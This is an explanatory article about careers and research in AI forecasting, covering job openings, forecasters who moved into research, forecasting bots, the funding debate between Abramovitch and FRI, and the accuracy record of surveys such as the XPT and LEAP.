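Students can start with a part-time assistantship. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Student Research Assistant* notice offers undergraduates and master's students about 10 hours of contract work a week at $20 an hour. They review literature, draft questions and help run tournaments. FRI's *Research Assistant* notice describes similar work for people who aren't students, with pay starting at the same rate. Both notices are undated, so the jobs may no longer be open. FRI has also advertised for a part-time content editor to interview experts and turn what they say into questions with clear resolution criteria.

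Companies that build or train AI models also offer contract work. In November 2026, FutureSearch, a start-up that makes forecasting bots, was looking for a research contractor to help develop tasks for training and testing models, according to its *Open Roles*. *Superforecaster*, an advertisement by the recruiter Mercor, offers work writing forecasts and explaining the reasoning behind them for an AI company's research. Mercor especially wants people from groups such as the Good Judgment Project and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, so this is one of the few jobs where a forecasting record is the main qualification.

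Fellowships suit people who want to write longer forecasts or scenarios. The MATS programme pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. One mentor is Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. The group also hires directly. In mid-2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI Futures Project* page listed a policy researcher post at $150,000 to $200,000 for people with five to nine years' experience.

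Public tournaments occasionally lead to openings too. In October 2025, Metaculus' *News* announced a policy challenge with RAND that offered $10,000 in prizes and "opportunities for students".

### People who moved from forecasting to research

People who recommend forecasting as a route into research often mention Lifland, Joel Becker and Peter Wildeford. All three did well on forecasting sites and went on to prominent work on AI, but their histories only partly support the advice.

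Lifland's case is the strongest of the three. He began as an engineer at Ought, where he already did work related to AI safety, and MATS's *Eli Lifland* says he worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant. He then co-founded Sage, which makes forecasting tools. In Ozzie Gooen's interview *Eli Lifland on Navigating the AI Alignment Landscape*, he credits Samotsvety with giving him good collaborators. He and one of them, Misha Yagudin, discussed a long report on AI risk for about an hour and a half several times a week, for at least two months. Forecasting helped Lifland find a study partner, but he also did months of unpaid reading and writing.

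Lifland also explains why a record on short questions may not impress a research employer. A forecaster on a public site might spend a few hours on a question, while a researcher might spend months. He thinks that on new subjects such as AI risk, most of the value comes from the research and the ways of thinking it produces rather than the final number. He described big-picture AI strategy as work with no established career path, though the AI Futures Project has since grown and created a few such jobs. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about *AI 2027*, he discusses forecasting the growth of computing power and how many companies will lead in AI.

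Becker's Manifold ranking is weak evidence of forecasting skill. He told Manifold in an interview that he reached the top mostly by trading on how much users would give to charity in June, then donating $4,200 at the last minute. This brought the total to $5,004, just inside the range he had bet on. He was already working at the FTX Foundation, a philanthropic organisation. Becker later joined METR and co-led a randomised study of whether AI tools made programmers faster. By then he had done economics research at Harvard and New York University and was the first author of a genetics study, according to AI Engineer's *Joel Becker*. This training explains his move to METR better than his Manifold ranking does. METR's *Joel Becker* now lists him as former staff.

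Clearer Thinking describes Peter Wildeford as one of Metaculus's top 50 forecasters. He spent five years as a data scientist in industry before running Rethink Priorities, a research group. According to IAPS's *Peter Wildeford*, he co-founded both that group and the think tank IAPS, so his career doesn't show that employers hire people for their forecasts.

A lawyer who co-wrote a report for Epoch AI on robot production has said that getting to do so would have been impossible without a top record on Metaculus. All these examples come from people who succeeded. Nobody has published how many strong forecasters applied for research jobs and were turned down, so the success rate is unknown.

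### Research on forecasting bots

Forecasting bots are creating new research questions as they catch up with people on ordinary forecasting questions. The *Senior LLM Researcher* job, listed on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board in July 2026, apparently by FRI, involves running studies that compare people with large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind most bots.

Conditional forecasts are a priority because clients want to know what a policy would change. According to Alexander, FRI tested bots on these forecasts around late 2025 and found that they did much worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought bots had improved but still trailed top superforecasters. The experts were working on an experiment that should give a better measure within a few months.

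Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a client about cause and effect. Suppose AI accidents are equally likely to be rising or falling. If they are rising, the government has an 80% chance of passing a safety law, which would cut the risk of a disaster from 60% to 50%. If they are falling, it has a 20% chance of passing the law, which would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. The law lowers the risk in both cases, yet the risk of disaster is 41% if the law passes and 20% if it doesn't, because the government is more likely to pass it when accidents are rising.

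To estimate a law's real effect on accidents, a forecaster has to compare cases in which accidents follow the same trend. Ten yes-or-no factors that affect the trend produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team to check but manageable for a bot. The estimate will still be wrong if the forecaster leaves out an important factor.

Researchers can't rerun history to check such answers, so FRI is using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. FRI's researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times. They can then compare how much the decision mattered with what the bots forecast. The real world is harder to predict than a game, but the tests may show how much accuracy bots lose as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal.

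Forecasting AI progress also needs work. Alexander argues that human superforecasters and bots have repeatedly underestimated it, though some experts he spoke to doubted there was a special problem. In summer 2026, forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a famous set of mathematics problems) that year, but it had solved one by November.

Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test because the answers take years to arrive. Testing a bot on past events avoids the wait, but the underlying model may have learned the outcomes in training. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that models can't reliably forecast as if they lacked that information. A fair ten-year test on events up to 2026 would need a model trained on nothing written after 2016, which would be far weaker than today's models.

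Another task is making forecasts consistent with each other. On the Manifold question, for example, the chance of passing 24 hours can't be higher than the chance of passing 20. Metaculus wanted its research engineer to build tools that detect such rules automatically and suggest factors that forecasters have missed. It listed statistics and causal inference as useful extras. FutureSearch's July 2026 job ad, *Research Scientist*, offers $125,000 to $225,000 plus equity and favours people who have studied LLMs, researched forecasting or built benchmarks. Someone who wants these jobs would probably gain more from learning to design and program experiments than from entering more tournaments.

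There are still few such posts, and small research groups can disappear quickly. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, founder Ozzie Gooen said he was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind and that QURI would make no new hires.

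## Whether forecasting improves decisions about AI

A forecast is worth paying for only if it could change what someone does. Suppose an AI company is considering a safeguard that costs $10 million and would prevent a $50 million loss. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 20%, because 20% of $50 million is $10 million. The company thinks the chance is 25%, so it plans to buy. If a sound forecast then puts the chance at 15%, the safeguard would prevent only $7.5 million of losses on average, and dropping it saves $2.5 million in expectation. A forecast that moved the company's estimate from 57% to 53% would not change its decision, because both figures are above 20%.

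The company has to pay for the forecast before it knows the answer. If it thinks 15% and 35% are equally likely answers, it has an even chance of saving $2.5 million, so the forecast is worth up to $1.25 million. If the possible answers are 21% and 29%, the forecast is worth nothing because both lead to the same decision. Precision near the threshold is also worth little, since moving from 21% to 19% reverses the decision but saves only $500,000.

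A bad forecast does damage. If the real chance is 25% and the forecaster says 15%, the company skips a safeguard it should have bought and loses an expected $2.5 million.

### The dispute over funding

Marcus Abramovitch, who spent about a year as the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, thinks forecasting has improved very few decisions and knows of no case where it demonstrably did so. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), he urges donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good, to stop paying for it. He estimates that they have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The same donors can point to hundreds of millions of hens living outside cages and about 200,000 lives saved from malaria as results of their other funding.

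His explanation is that funders started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems it might solve. He says forecasting is fun, so people can feel productive moving a market from 57% to 53% even when nobody will act on the difference. He accepts that the early grants may have been reasonable gambles, but thinks funders who gamble on big successes must stop when the successes don't come. He also argues that if forecasts were useful, most of the money would go to teams answering important questions rather than to platforms and software.

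The $100 million figure is hard to check because Abramovitch gives no full breakdown. Open Philanthropy's main grants to Metaculus, FRI and the University of Maryland laboratory come to about $37 million. One commenter on the essay put AI-related forecasting at perhaps $10 million a year, and only if that includes groups such as METR. The Swift Centre, which runs forecasting projects and workshops for governments and companies, denied having received millions in grants, and Abramovitch agreed to correct the essay. His argument doesn't depend on the exact total, though, because even $37 million should have produced some better decisions that people can point to.

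Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied that forecasting has influenced important decisions but most details are confidential. He said FRI has informed AI companies' policies on managing the risks of more capable models and has advised senior US national security officials.

His clearest public example involves Coefficient Giving. In 2022 FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI and other threats to humanity. Participants expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving later requested proposals for better benchmarks, cited the tournament in its announcement and told FRI that the forecasts had played a part. The decision has a traceable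 link to forecasting, but nobody knows whether the funder would have made the same request without the forecasts.

Rosenberg thinks the fair comparison is with think tanks and data publishers such as Epoch AI, whose benefits are also spread across many readers. By that standard, citations are some evidence of value, and both the International AI Safety Report and the AI Index cite FRI. He argues that since governments and foundations are spending billions of dollars on AI policy, it makes sense to spend a tiny fraction of that on clearer expectations.

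Rosenberg also concedes that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. He says forecasts work best alongside detailed research on the same question, which often doesn't exist. He adds that FRI's panels include few people who expect AI to transform the world soon, so they can't yet provide a good test of that view against more gradual ones. He is uncertain whether forecasting research will have enough impact in future, and has promised a fuller account of FRI's record.

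Critics answered that informing a decision doesn't necessarily improve it. Abramovitch suggested that FRI estimate how much each changed decision was worth and how much FRI raised the chance of the change. By that method, raising the chance of a $50 million improvement by 10 percentage points would be worth $5 million, about twice what FRI spent in 2024.

Another commenter suspected that FRI had made AI companies' policies worse, because superforecasters in the XPT thought AI was very unlikely to cause human extinction (their median estimate was 0.38% by 2100). Rosenberg replied that FRI's work with companies has mostly been about biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. Their agreement doesn't prove they are right. He accepted that claims of influence aren't enough, and said FRI shares its confidential cases with funders, who assess their value. Job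 applicants can't see those cases, so they have to judge FRI's impact mainly from the benchmark example and citations.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, and some of its forecasts about AI can now be checked. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored participants' answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall and much more accurate than educated members of the public, but superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress.

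Forecasters were especially wrong about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, of reaching gold-medal standard by July 2025, which it did that month. Their Brier scores on this question would be about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst score. A single surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. But FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that both groups also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, which are benchmarks for mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%.

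Errors like these can reverse a decision. For example, a client might have considered a safeguard against AI with olympiad-level reasoning that was worth buying if the chance of such an AI by July 2025 was above 5%. The superforecasters' forecast would have led the client to reject it, and the experts' forecast to buy it. A client who chose advisers for their record in geopolitics would have followed the superforecasters and made the wrong choice.

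More recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd chose which predictions to compare, and company leaders have commercial reasons to be optimistic whether or not progress is fast. His comparison is therefore better evidence that forecasters underestimated progress than that company leaders' future predictions will be accurate.

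Superforecasters may have adjusted their views since the XPT, in which they were more cautious than experts about AI progress. In FRI's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. *Introducing LEAP* describes FRI's standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), as a three-year project that also surveys the public.

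In LEAP's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the public 35% (FRI, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

FRI also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panelists considered a slow scenario for 2030, in which AI is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

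| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Without a scenario, experts put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

Brier scores can't show which of these low probabilities is right. If no catastrophe happens by 2050, a forecaster who said 1% will score 0.0001 and one who said 5% will score 0.0025, a difference much smaller than luck would produce on any ordinary question. A government also can't decide what to do from these numbers alone, because it can't simply choose slow progress. It needs to know the risk with and without a particular law or safeguard. The 62% is hard to use because the question counts an accident that kills 50 people together with one that does $100 billion in damage, though the first may justify far less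 spending.

Decision-makers may not need precise forecasts of AI catastrophe, because even a 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity would justify very expensive safeguards. They would gain more from conditional forecasts of how well particular safeguards work.

Clients also need to know what a number means. In LEAP's first survey, FRI asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. Their average answer was 23%, which FRI first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could be sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid progress" and still think it had almost no chance of happening. FRI corrected the wording in November 2025 after readers objected.

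### Getting forecasts to decision-makers

Some forecasters think the main problem is getting forecasts to the people who make decisions. The Swift Centre's executive director, a former UK Treasury adviser, says officials often don't know which risks to ask about. Senior staff may send a paper back as too technical if it contains a raw percentage. On this view, a slightly better Brier score is less useful than discovering that two people in a meeting have estimates 40 percentage points apart. The Swift Centre says it is advising a UK minister's team on a central policy and has worked with leading AI companies. It earns most of its money from such projects, so it has a financial interest in this argument.

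A grant investigator at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, came to a similar view after looking into a new forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost everyone the investigator interviewed saw good forecasts as a by-product. They cared more about writing useful questions, making disagreements explicit and breaking an argument into parts that people could check. The investigator knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%.

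Past attempts to introduce forecasting support this view. In *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*, Paal reports that US intelligence agencies didn't adopt the methods that won their own tournament. Microsoft, Google and Goldman Sachs tried internal prediction markets, but most organisations that try such markets abandon them.

A forecasting tournament can take little work to run. Norway's defence research establishment ran one for three years, with 1,375 participants and 240 questions, for less than half a researcher's annual work. But staff also need time to learn the methods and research the questions, and Paal notes that the Good Judgment Project didn't study these demands as rigorously as the gains in accuracy.

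Precise questions can also miss what a decision-maker wants to know. Tetlock calls this the trade-off between rigour and relevance. LEAP's ninth survey, for example, asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. An AI company planning for government intervention would have wanted to know about both kinds of restriction.

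*Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* describes cases where people wanted to use forecasts but didn't get useful ones. It attributes forecasting's limited impact more to a shortage of important questions, and to weak incentives for forecasters to spend time on them or work together, than to unwilling decision-makers. If that's right, a researcher who can turn a client's problem into a good question may add more than another accurate forecaster.

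Forecasts may be easier to introduce in AI safety than in government. Alexander thinks politicians are hard to persuade, but that many people who work on AI safety already take forecasts seriously, which means good forecasts could quickly reach grantmakers. Cheap forecasts from bots would also let a policy team get predictions on its own questions. But Alexander's plan depends on bots getting better at predicting AI progress.

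### Shared expectations and whom to trust

Eli Lifland, who helps run AI Digest's yearly survey, makes a different case for forecasting surveys. He doesn't expect the survey's predictions to be directly useful for important decisions. He wants to establish publicly how fast AI is moving compared with what people expected, and to find out who predicts it best. Epoch AI says the survey helps track whether events are moving towards a world like the one in *AI 2027*, where AI speeds up AI research.

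*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that LEAP's repeated surveys of the same people may show which experts respond best to new evidence. Rosenberg says FRI is using the panel to identify the top forecasters of AI.

Knowing whose forecasts to trust could change more decisions than a small gain in accuracy. FRI contrasts the experts' estimate of a 2% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. A government that learned which view was closer to the truth might change its whole approach to AI.

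Such surveys can't yet settle that dispute. Lifland notes that in the 2025 survey, people who expected AGI before 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. He also worries that readers have made too much of two well-known forecasters' high rankings, given how few questions there were. He spent only 18 hours setting up the 2026 survey, but called the decision to run it "borderline".

Lifland is more enthusiastic about work such as *AI 2027*. Abramovitch expects its most aggressive predictions to fail and make people who warn about AI look foolish. Lifland shares some of that worry but points out that many readers have judged the scenario by whether events are moving in its direction rather than by its exact dates.

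### Evidence from experiments

The Good Judgment Project's randomised experiments showed that training and teamwork make forecasts more accurate, but they didn't test whether anyone made better decisions as a result. A researcher who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a site that collects forecasts of research results, said in the discussion of Abramovitch's essay that they knew of no randomised trial on that question but were planning one.

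A randomized trial would give forecasts to some decision-makers at random and compare their choices, and ideally the results, with those of the rest. It would need many similar decisions. Suppose a foundation uses forecasts for half its grants, and this raises the share that succeed from 50% to 60%. The trial would need about 770 grants in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. Large funders might make that many over several years, but governments pass too few comparable AI laws for a trial like this.

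For rare, large decisions, careful records are a more realistic source of evidence. Before seeing a forecast, the decision-maker could write down what they plan to do and what probability would change their mind. A reviewer could later see whether the forecast changed the decision and, once the outcome is known, whether the change looks wise. Paid forecasters and researchers could ask clients to do this at the start of a project, even if the record must stay confidential for some years.
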